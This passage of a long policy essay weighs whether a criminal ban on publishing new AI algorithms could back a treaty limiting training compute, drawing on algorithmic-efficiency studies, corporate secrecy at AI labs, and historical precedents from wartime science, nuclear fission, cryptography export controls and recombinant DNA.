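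Governments could see steady progress coming and tighten the rules, but a sudden jump might give them very little warning. The transformer's 7.2-fold saving was worth about two years of ordinary progress. Another jump of that size would bring models that now take up to 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations within the treaty's limit, including one like DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues are particularly concerned about inventions that make much better use of fine-tuning or of the compute spent on running a model.

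The worry about other kinds of AI is the most speculative. Scher and colleagues expect methods outside deep learning to need far less compute, so the treaty would fail if one succeeded. They do not estimate how likely this is, and there is no trend to extrapolate because nobody has built such a system. But even a small chance is a reason to consider restricting research, since limits on chips would offer almost no protection against such methods.

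ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by Leahy and Alfour, argues that if the United States banned new datacentres, AI companies would put the money and talent into better algorithms, which could let their existing datacentres run increasingly powerful models. The argument concerns a national ban on construction, but an international limit on training would create the same incentive, because a method that halves the necessary compute is worth more when nobody can buy extra chips.

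As evidence of what algorithms can do, Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI employee. OpenAI may have spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2, an early language model from 2019, and training an equivalent model now costs about $73. This drop is impressive, but it supports their argument less than it seems to. It reflects cheaper computing as well as better algorithms, and the cost still fell by a factor of only 2.5 a year over about seven years, less than Ho and colleagues' estimate for algorithms alone. However, GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and small models may have gained less from better algorithms than large ones.

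### Whether small machines share in the gains

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced the historical gains. They trained small transformers, replaced modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most components saved less than half the compute. All the changes they tested, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to transformers, together cut compute only about 7.9-fold. Even after they added other researchers' estimates for things they had not tested, such as better data, the total was less than 100-fold at small scale, whereas Ho and colleagues' trend implies about 22,000-fold over roughly the same period.

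Gundlach and colleagues think that scale explains most of the gap. When they trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. They calculate an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and, for an early form of transformer, 352-fold at the 2023 level, which they put at 1.3 × 10²² operations. Chinchilla scaling, a better way of dividing compute between more weights and more text, also helped large models most. Measured on a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain, which works out at about 2.1-fold a year.

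This is the best objection to the second premise, because it suggests that the gains from better algorithms depend partly on having more chips. Developers' compute budgets grew about fourfold a year, which let them get increasing gains from the same few inventions. A law that stopped this growth would also stop some of what looks like algorithmic progress, even if researchers kept publishing freely. Gundlach and colleagues say that regulatory limits on compute may slow algorithmic progress substantially. Another Epoch AI article, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports a similar pattern in a review of earlier research.

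*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a simple model of how better algorithms affect capability when compute is limited. Researchers usually assume that capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. In an extreme alternative, capability equals min(A, T) × T, so better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. If T is stuck at 10 and A rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 100 to 1,000 under the usual assumption but stays at 100 under the alternative. In the second case, a ban on algorithms would add nothing to the limit on compute.

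But the same paper suggests that scaling up compute may have led researchers to algorithms that favour large scale. If governments made chips scarce, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well on a few of them, as Leahy and Alfour predict. There is little historical evidence of how well they would succeed, because no government has ever stopped the growth of compute.

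The experiments also used much smaller models than those at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues' largest transformer had 29 million weights, and their figures for 2023 extrapolate far beyond anything they trained. They did not test reinforcement learning or any innovation after 2023. Epoch AI notes in its survey that AI capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if the gains come mainly from scale.

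The small training runs in these experiments are also far smaller than those the treaty would allow. The estimate of less than 100-fold is for runs of about 10¹⁵ operations, which an H100 finishes in a few seconds. In a year, one H100 can perform about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the level at which Gundlach and colleagues find the full 3,360-fold gain. The treaty would let people keep sixteen H100s without monitoring. A model trained on such a cluster could therefore benefit from the transformer as much as the notable models of 2023 did. The only gains beyond its reach would be those from future inventions whose advantages appear at much larger scales.

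### Catching up and going further

Scher's factors of 16 and 60 are for catching up with a capability that someone has already reached, which he distinguishes from pushing the frontier forward. Catching up is probably easier because developers already know that the capability is possible, and they can often use the leading model's answers to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. But a model trained this way does not normally surpass the one it was trained on.

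If the halt succeeded, there would be no superintelligence to catch up with, so the first people to build one would have to go well beyond the best existing models using only the compute they could get legally or hide. The second premise therefore depends on progress at the frontier while compute is limited, which none of these estimates measures directly. Ho and colleagues warn that their work gives no compelling evidence that anyone can, now or in the future, train extremely small models to match much larger ones. However, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* suggests that progress toward a capability may often be faster before anyone reaches it, because the old methods would have needed an astronomical amount of compute.

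Even after a halt begins, groups with fewer and fewer chips would be able to match the AI systems that already exist. This would be dangerous if those systems could already help with AI research. And if a secret project did build a superintelligence, others could probably do the same with less computing power.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The "access effect" lets more people reach a given level of performance, and the "performance effect" lets each of them do better with the same budget. Normally, the biggest spenders reach new capabilities first, so a government that watches the largest computing clusters will see the danger before it spreads. A halt would stop the biggest spenders from advancing, but the performance effect would continue for everyone else, and a small group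 might eventually surpass the models that were the best when the halt began.

Pilz and colleagues still think overseeing large clusters is useful. But they say it may be inadequate if individuals could use AI to do great harm or if the models are inherently uncontrollable, and that governments may then need moratoria on specific areas of research. Their basic model also assumes that everyone has equal access to more efficient methods. A publication ban would be meant to prevent that equal access. It could keep small groups from learning new methods even if large companies kept discovering them.

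The strength of the second premise also depends on how long the halt has to last. Scher and colleagues say that five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they want a treaty that could last for decades. If a limit on compute slowed algorithmic progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, the compute needed for a given result would fall about eightfold in five years, and governments could allow for that by setting the limit ten times lower at the start. In 20 years, the compute needed would fall more than 3,000-fold. A run that takes 10²⁴ operations today would then take about 3 × 10²⁰, which sixteen H100s could finish in 13 hours.

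## How far AI progress depends on publication

A publication ban can slow the improvement of algorithms only if researchers need one another's papers to improve them. Proponents mainly cite the transformer as evidence that they do, and it is good evidence that they did in 2017. But the companies that train the most capable models now seem to keep more of their methods secret.

### What a paper does for other researchers

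The most obvious benefit of publishing a method is that other people can use it. Researchers at Stanford and the University at Buffalo posted the FlashAttention paper and its code in 2022, and companies soon used the method to train models far larger than a university could afford. A publication ban would stop this kind of transfer. But it would presumably let people at the same company share algorithms, since otherwise it would ban research in teams. An engineer at a large company who invented the next FlashAttention could still send the code to a colleague the same day.

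The company would lose outsiders' inventions, which may be a considerable loss. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind two large language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100 chips provide, so a well-equipped university group could have developed them.

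Papers also let researchers combine ideas from different places. DeepSeek built R1 using Google's transformer, the Mixture-of-Experts approach that academic researchers introduced in 1991, and its own training method, GRPO. Under a ban, a company could still combine its own discoveries with everything published beforehand. That stock of ideas is very large, so the loss of new papers would probably affect the company only gradually.

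Researchers also save time by learning what does not work. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects that AI developers would duplicate less effort if they gave up trade secrecy. If five companies each test the same twenty ideas, they run a hundred experiments to learn what they could have learned from twenty. However, few researchers write up their failures and companies rarely announce theirs, so much of this duplication already happens without a ban. Under a ban, colleagues at the same company could still look up each other's failed runs.

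The training of new researchers would suffer more. Doctoral students typically learn the field by reproducing recent papers and then writing their own, and AI companies hire many of them. Companies could train these recruits themselves, but the recruits would arrive without having done up-to-date research. The loss would take years to matter, because researchers who already have the skills could keep working for decades.

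Those researchers also carry ideas from one company to another when they change jobs. Bostrom considers the movement of staff and interns an important way for ideas to spread, and a publication ban would do little to prevent it. California, where many of the leading companies are based, does not enforce most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. Trade-secret law forbids them to take documents or pass on confidential methods, but it is hard to prove that someone suggested an experiment because they already knew it would work.

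According to Bostrom, researchers also prefer employers who let them publish because publishing builds their reputation, and this motive is probably strongest among the most capable young researchers. A company that stopped publishing on its own would lose some of them to its rivals. But if the law stopped every AI company from publishing, none could attract researchers by offering more openness, and high salaries would keep many of them in the field. Universities could not make up for the loss as easily, because academics need publications to get jobs and grants.

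A company with hundreds of researchers and plenty of chips would therefore keep most of these benefits, at least in part, while a small group that depends on reading other people's work would mostly lose them.

### What the leading companies still publish

When Bostrom wrote his paper, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, according to a count by the startup Zeta Alpha, reported by Sifted. Only Meta and the rest of Google had more influence.

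OpenAI broke with this custom in March 2023. Its technical report on GPT-4 gave test results but withheld the model's size, architecture, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety.

DeepMind seems to have moved in the same direction. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The new policies included a six-month embargo on some papers and a requirement for several approvals, according to Investing.com's summary, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). An excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) says that the embargo covers "strategic" papers on generative AI, and quotes a DeepMind researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding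 AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the lab held back work that made Google's models look weaker or that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's.

These accounts all repeat the same newspaper article, so they count as one piece of evidence. But the newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), and the commercial motive is plausible.

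It is harder to say how much of their research the companies publish in 2026, because outsiders cannot count what they withhold. They still release long documents about new models, but these mostly describe tests of the finished product. Scher says it is not even publicly established how much a shortage of compute holds back frontier research. According to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Google was overhauling DeepMind's research strategy and had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors, whose system predicts the shapes of proteins. That suggests a change in priorities, though the report was about staff, not publication.

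Secrecy has not given the leading companies much of a lead. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best models overall. Scher similarly guesses that open-source methods are perhaps several months behind the frontier. DeepMind's reported embargo on papers is longer, at six months, so followers can often match a leading model before an embargoed paper would appear.

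The followers can train on the answers of the leading models, hire people who built those models, and read the papers that other followers publish, such as DeepSeek's on R1. The short lag is therefore better evidence that one company cannot protect its lead by not publishing than that the whole field could progress without papers.

### What scientists lost after 1914

The First World War gives a better idea of what happens when researchers suddenly lose access to each other's work. It split most of the scientific world between the Allies and the German-led Central Powers. Foreign journals arrived late, conferences admitted only one side or did not take place, and Allied scientists continued to boycott their former enemies after the war.

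Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, compiled lists of the world's university scientists in 1900 and 1914 and collected the papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. After 1914, the share of citations going to recent research from the opposing camp in World War I fell by about 85% relative to research from home. Citations to that camp's pre-war research did not fall disproportionately. This suggests that scientists did not know about the newer work, since a political refusal to cite the enemy would have reduced citations to the older papers too.

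The economists compared fields that had relied on the best research from the other camp, such as American biochemistry, with fields that had relied on the best research from home, such as American biology. After 1914, the American biochemists' yearly output of papers fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of foreign research lost at least twice as much as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. Those cut off from the best foreign work also produced less research that earned Nobel Prize nominations, and they coined fewer scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

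Iaria and colleagues checked whether the war itself could explain their results. The results remained when they left out chemists, many of whom were developing weapons, and the scientists who depended on foreign research did not die in unusual numbers. The study therefore strongly supports the claim that scientists need access to the best recent work.

It is weaker support for a ban meant to stop superintelligence. Suppose, very roughly, that losing access to papers slowed algorithmic progress by 30% from the earlier rate of threefold a year. The fall from 10²⁵ operations to 10²² would then take nine years instead of 6.3. That delay would be useful, but much shorter than the decades the treaty is meant to provide.

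### Secret patents in the Second World War

American policy in the next war was closer to a publication ban. From July 1940, the United States Patent Office could order an inventor to keep an application secret, and from 1941 anyone who disobeyed risked up to two years in prison. The office issued about 11,200 of these orders, on inventions as varied as radar and synthetic rubber, and cancelled nearly all the remaining ones in November 1945. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used this sudden end to study the effects of secrecy, because inventions filed in 1940 had typically stayed secret for years and those filed in 1945 for only a few months.

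Gross checked whether later patents cited the secret inventions, using ordinary patents from the same year and field as a comparison. Across all inventors, longer secrecy had no clear effect. But among inventors without government contracts for war research, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited at least once than those from 1940, after adjusting for the ordinary patents. The difference came mainly from inventions that followed three or four years later, and then faded. Gross thinks a generation of follow-up inventions was lost, but that people did not permanently forget the original ideas.

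Contractors showed no such loss, perhaps partly because they could ask permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers. If so, an AI company with many researchers who can talk freely to each other may resemble the contractors more than the isolated inventors.

The orders also drove some firms out of the affected fields. Gross estimates that a firm whose wartime applications in a field had all become secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in the five years after the war than if none had. The estimate is 67 points for small firms and 22 for large ones, though the large-firm estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. He cannot be sure whether the firms invented less or just stopped applying for patents, but he thinks the first is more likely because small firms reacted so strongly.

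A publication ban would probably discourage AI companies much less than the wartime orders discouraged inventors. Those orders kept inventors from getting a patent and often from selling the invention at all. Gross found that hardly any of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues of the large chemical manufacturer Du Pont, though the gap had closed by 1949. An AI company under a publication ban could still use its secret algorithm to train a model and immediately charge people for access.

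In other ways, the wartime studies may understate a ban's effects. American biochemists could still read British and American papers after 1914, and the Patent Office left about 24 of every 25 applications alone. A worldwide ban on publishing new AI algorithms would leave researchers much less to read. But AI researchers can exchange code in seconds and learn from a rival's product by using it, while American biochemists had no similar way to learn from Germans' unpublished results.

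Gross's findings on concealment should encourage proponents of a ban. New words from secret patents became noticeably more common in books and other patents only from 1945, so the secrecy orders seem to have kept the technology hidden. But he could not determine how the orders affected the total amount of invention. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war.

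### Making the same discovery twice

Secrecy achieves less if someone else soon makes the same discovery. Between 1970 and 1986, for example, researchers in several countries more or less independently worked out backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each weight in a neural network should change.

A more recent example is the training of models to reason step by step. OpenAI previewed its o1 model in September 2024 and said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, but not exactly how. Four months later, DeepSeek published R1, and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, described a similar method in the same week. OpenAI said it had some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the answers of OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek's discovery may not have been fully independent. Knowing that the approach worked also helped, and a publication ban would not prevent competitors from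 learning this unless it also stopped companies from announcing new products.

These anecdotes cannot show how long a typical algorithm would stay secret, but a simple calculation shows why that matters. Suppose that five companies are looking for a method and each independently has a 30% chance of finding it in any given year. The chance that at least one finds it within a year is 83%. The other companies then have to keep looking unless the successful one publishes, so secrecy in this example delays the spread of the method even though it does not delay the first discovery.

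The result is different if a superintelligence requires several discoveries. If it requires three such methods and companies publish freely, there is a 58% chance that all three are public within a year. If the companies keep their results secret, the chance that at least one company has found all three is only 13% after one year, 51% after two and 81% after three. Secrecy therefore delays the danger by a little over a year in this example, and would delay it longer if the methods were harder to find or more numerous. The real delay would probably be shorter than calculated, because companies poach each other's staff.

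### Who would feel the ban

A publication ban would hold back a small group, such as a university laboratory, much more than a company with thousands of employees. Bostrom argues that if every developer had to make all the necessary discoveries itself, a group's odds of winning the race to superintelligence would grow faster than its size, so a team twice as large would be more than twice as likely to win. If research were open and the winner only had to add a final insight to what everyone knew, the odds would grow roughly in proportion to size.

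The main objection to banning publication alone is that academics would lose their usual way of working, while companies that already keep their best methods secret would carry on. Those companies might even do more research. Economists have long argued that firms invest in new ideas partly because they can profit from having them to themselves. Bostrom thinks a rule forcing AI developers to be more open could slow progress for this reason, though he reaches no firm conclusion because openness also helps progress. By the same reasoning, a ban on publication may encourage companies to invest more.

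Bostrom also expects a little more openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of AI development. This is weak evidence that a criminal ban on publication would have little effect, because he was writing about small steps from a starting point that was already quite open, and a ban would be a very large step in the other direction.

He does give proponents a different reason to favor secrecy. Openness makes the race closer, because rivals with the same algorithms differ mainly in their chips and data. In a close race, a developer that needs six months to finish and test its safeguards may lose its lead by taking that time. A ban on publishing could preserve the lead while the developer does this work. But this helps only if the leader uses the time well, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not want anyone to win the race.

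Their allies at MIRI have a better reply, which is that fuller proposals, such as the MIRI treaty, also ban the research. Scher's more recent paper lists non-proliferation of algorithms and data as one of 28 possible ways to enforce such a ban. He writes that it would delay secret projects at first but would not give lasting assurance that they had stopped advancing, because algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect.

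This reply answers the objection, but it also makes publication less important to the argument. If a law stops companies from doing the research, it hardly matters whether they would have published it. A ban on publishing would then mainly affect people who illegally continue the research in secret. It might be quite effective against them, because they would be working in small, poorly funded groups, which gain the most from reading each other's results.

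Either ban would also have to be international. A national publication ban would not stop domestic companies from reading papers published abroad, and a national research ban would give other countries time to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, they think the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

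### When AI systems do the research

Companies may soon depend even less on published papers because AI systems are doing more of their research. The available figures come from the companies themselves. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February 2026. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

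OpenAI claims in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) to have built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. But according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention.

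Neither company has shown that its systems can find an important new algorithm without help, and deciding which experiment to run is a different task from writing code. Both companies have commercial reasons to make their progress sound impressive. Even so, Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share, and perhaps all, of AI research by the time an international agreement takes effect.

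A law aimed at human authors would be much less effective if AI systems did the research, because it relies on people's fear of prison and their need for colleagues, training and recognition. An AI system cannot go to prison and does not need a publication record to get a job. If one copy of a model found a better training method, the company could immediately give that method to thousands of other copies without anyone writing a paper. The people who ran the system could still go to prison, but there would be fewer of them, and they would not have to tell anyone outside the company about the method.

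Automated research would also make rediscovery faster. In the earlier example, if it raised each company's yearly chance of finding each method from 30% to 60%, the chance that at least one company secretly finds all three within a year would rise from 13% to 70%.

Scher points out that most AI research currently requires both human experts and compute, but will require only compute once AI systems are good enough at the work. A secret project would still need a copy of a capable model, so governments would have to deny it both the chips and the weights of such models, and a ban on papers would restrict access to neither.

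## Earlier attempts to keep research unpublished

Physicists, cryptographers and biologists have all come under pressure, sometimes from their own colleagues, to hold back research that might be dangerous. American physicists kept several of the most important facts about nuclear fission out of print for most of the Second World War. American officials later tried to restrict research on cryptography, the science of codes, but achieved very little. They had more legal power than the physicists, but the researchers disagreed with them, and readers needed only a computer to use the research.

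### Nuclear fission

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about nuclear secrecy since the early 1930s. He saw that if a neutron could split an atomic nucleus and release more neutrons, those might split further nuclei in a chain reaction that could supply power or destroy a city. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium. Szilard, by then in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976).

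On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group, that it might become necessary to publish nothing, and that a cable would follow if anyone agreed to this. No cable had come by March, when the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Physicists at Columbia had found the same thing. Szilard and another refugee, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to keep it secret, and Fermi reluctantly asked *Physical Review* to delay the Columbia papers.

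Szilard and his friends then proposed that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, so that the date of receipt would prove who had been first, but that the journals not print them until it seemed safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised to support the plan, a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along although he doubted it would work.

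Joliot refused. The official American history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), attributes this to one American letter that had appeared before everyone had joined the pact. In recollections that Weart collected, the French physicists gave several other reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy in principle, and he and his colleagues could hardly believe that everyone would keep to a pact that came, as far as they knew, from two refugees. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed for research into nuclear power. They also expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

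On 22 April 1939 the French team published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. The attempt to keep the research unpublished had delayed the Columbia papers by a few weeks but had not delayed the French papers.

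The second attempt, a year later, went much better. The American government still would not act, and in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard had already withheld one of his own papers on reactors. His most valuable success was keeping a measurement of carbon unpublished. A reactor needs a material called a moderator to slow neutrons down, and carbon is suitable only if it absorbs hardly any of them. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured the absorption and found it extremely small. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the number, but he kept it secret after a senior colleague, George Pegram, sided with Szilard.

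German scientists made their own measurements later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. His caution seems right, since the Germans could have corrected the mistake themselves and their project remained far smaller than the American one.

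In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step in the process that turns ordinary uranium into plutonium, a material for bombs. They had not seen its connection to fission. Protests from as far away as Britain helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuade journal editors to send possibly sensitive papers to a committee, which told them whether to print each one. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually with their original dates, so that the authors would get credit.

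Smyth calls this voluntary arrangement very successful and praises the scientists for their complete cooperation. They had strong reasons to cooperate. German troops were overrunning France, the field was small, and one editor, John Tate of the *Physical Review*, handled nearly all important American physics papers. Most of the physicists soon moved to war work anyway, and the number of papers sent to the committee fell almost to nothing. In May 1940, Szilard had persuaded Louis Turner to withhold his paper predicting the plutonium route, which appeared only in 1946.

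Withholding the papers slowed the people who would have read them, but the physicists who stopped publishing continued their work and built the bomb. They kept their results secret so that their side could build it before Germany did. Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build superintelligence, so the episode is stronger evidence for their view that scientists can keep a secret than for their view that a ban on publishing would stop the work.

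### The born-secret rule

After the war the army wanted to relax its restrictions. APS News (2024) describes a statement that reached the *Physical Review* in April 1946 and asked for the release of useful information where national security allowed. But nobody was sure what private scientists could publish. Early that year a group of physicists sent the publisher McGraw-Hill a book on nuclear fission and insisted that any physicist in the world could have worked out its contents from Smyth's history and the recent literature. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* explains that wartime censorship of the press had been voluntary. The government could prosecute a scientist who gave defence secrets to a newspaper, but its power to prosecute the newspaper was much less clear.

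Congress chose secrecy in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered the design of atomic weapons, the production of the material for them, and the use of that material for power. Under the "born secret" rule, such information is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out without seeing any government document. This rule is the closest American precedent for a law against publishing new AI algorithms. It still applies to weapons, though the government has released a great deal about power reactors. A federal court has upheld it only once, in a 1979 case against a magazine.

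No one can say how long the rule delayed other countries. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, with the help of spies who had taken designs from the American project during the war. Britain, France and China had followed by 1964. Most countries have never built a bomb, but probably more because of treaties, alliances and the difficulty of getting fissile material than because of secrecy.

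The rule has lasted partly because it inconveniences few people. Most experts on weapon design work for governments, no company sells bombs to the public, and physicists can have excellent careers without studying weapon design. An AI researcher who had to avoid better ways of training models would be unable to work on much of the field.

### What the silence gave away

Secrecy can itself be informative. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from some recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a weapon and wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to build one too, according to Scientific Russia's short biography, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

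The censorship was obvious. TIME reported that American scientific publications had adopted it to keep useful data from the enemy, and that the *Physical Review* had so little left to print that it came out once a month instead of twice.

However, Flyorov's letter was probably not decisive. Soviet spies had reported British and American work on the bomb soon after Germany invaded in June 1941, according to *Bomb geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, says that both intelligence reports and Stalin's own scientists prompted the small weapons programme he started in late 1942 or early 1943. One of those scientists, Maslov, had already proposed military work on atomic energy in February 1941, in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*. He relied on recent papers, most of them published abroad, so the Americans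 had started censoring too late to hide the basic idea.

If a ban stopped all publication of AI algorithms worldwide, missing papers would not reveal who had a secret project. But a regulator that allowed some papers and blocked others would reveal which ideas it considered dangerous. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, faced this problem in the 1970s. The Stanford cryptographer Martin Hellman wanted to avoid conflict with the agency and asked which areas of research he should leave alone. Its staff would not tell him, as he recalled in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014).

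### Cryptography

United States export rules on cryptography once came close, on paper, to banning the publication of new algorithms. The government put cryptography on its list of munitions in 1954, alongside tanks and missiles, and by the early 1980s anyone who willfully exported a listed item without a licence risked two years in prison and a $100,000 fine. The rules also covered unclassified technical data, including any technology that advanced the state of the art in an area of significant military use. In *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, Pierce (1984) complains that this definition made it hard to say what the rules left out. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), officials applied the rules even to open scientific meetings inside the country, because a foreigner in the audience might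 carry the information home.

Governments had also kept their own discoveries secret, and one case gives a rare measure of how long an algorithm can stay secret. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, had worked out public-key cryptography by 1974. It lets anyone encrypt a message with a published key, but only the owner of the matching private key can read it, so strangers can communicate securely without first exchanging a secret. Hellman and Whitfield Diffie published the same idea in 1976 without knowing about the British work, and three researchers at MIT soon found a practical version called RSA. GCHQ did not disclose its earlier work until 1997, but the method itself had stayed secret for only about three years, according to *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's history for the NSA.

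In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in a letter that its upcoming symposium at Cornell might break the export rules. He seems to have acted on his own. Stanford's lawyer thought that Hellman and his students could legally publish, but added that the university could not serve a jail sentence for them if they were convicted. Hellman presented the students' papers himself while they stood beside him on stage, and nobody prosecuted them. Meanwhile the inventors of RSA offered a copy of their report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and got 7,000 requests.

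The Patent Office also tried secrecy orders under a 1951 law, the peacetime successor to the wartime system that Gross studied. George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, learned in 1978 that he could face two years in prison if he disclosed the principles of his encryption device to anyone but federal agents. Three engineers in Seattle got a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that after a public outcry, the office withdrew Davida's order within a few months and the engineers' order that October.

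The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, but according to an internal NSA history, his bill had no chance of passing. He settled for a voluntary system. From the early 1980s, cryptographers could send the agency their papers when they submitted them to a journal, and were free to ignore its advice. Wallerstein counted about 46 papers sent for review by 1982. The agency objected to two and reached an agreement with the authors both times.

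Pierce calls the voluntary review system a failure and quotes a view that researchers had all but ignored it. Wallerstein's count suggests that this is too harsh, because the whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year. But the NSA worried that a single "blockbuster" paper might not be submitted, and a voluntary system could not prevent that. Inman told Stanford Magazine that the review lasted about a decade, then broke down as uses for cryptography multiplied.

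Officials had more success with research funding and technical standards, which let them discourage the use of strong encryption without having to suppress papers. The NSA reviewed proposals for government research grants, and one agency's terms required a grantee to hold back possibly sensitive results for up to 60 days while officials decided whether to classify them. The NSA also persuaded IBM to accept a 56-bit key for the national encryption standard, after IBM had proposed 64 bits and the NSA 48. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so the change from 64 bits to 56 made the code 256 times easier to break by trying every key.

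By the 1990s the argument was about software. In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email that used the RSA method. It soon spread around the world, and Zimmermann called it the worldwide standard in his 1993 testimony to Congress (*Zimmermann testimony to House subcommittee*). Customs officers investigated how it had left the country. Zimmermann said he had not put it on the internet himself, and prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). His supporters printed the program as a book, which they could export legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer.

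The US government moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996, as courts were beginning to treat program code as speech. In January 2000 it let people export freely available source code without prior review (Federal Register, 2000). Some requirements for notification, review and licensing remained in 2002 (Federal Register, 2002). But by then banks and online shops needed strong encryption, and American software companies were tired of selling weaker versions of their products to foreigners.

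The restrictions seem to have delayed publication by a few months at most. They may have delayed the use of strong encryption by years, but because few people wanted it for a long time, nobody can say how many. Inman recalled that foreign governments adopted the new methods much more slowly than he had feared, so the damage to American intelligence was smaller too. He now thinks he should have asked how quickly researchers could make the new systems available to protect companies.

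### Recombinant DNA and bird flu

Biologists have been more willing to restrain themselves, but mostly for short periods. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that they could create a germ that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from tumour viruses into them.

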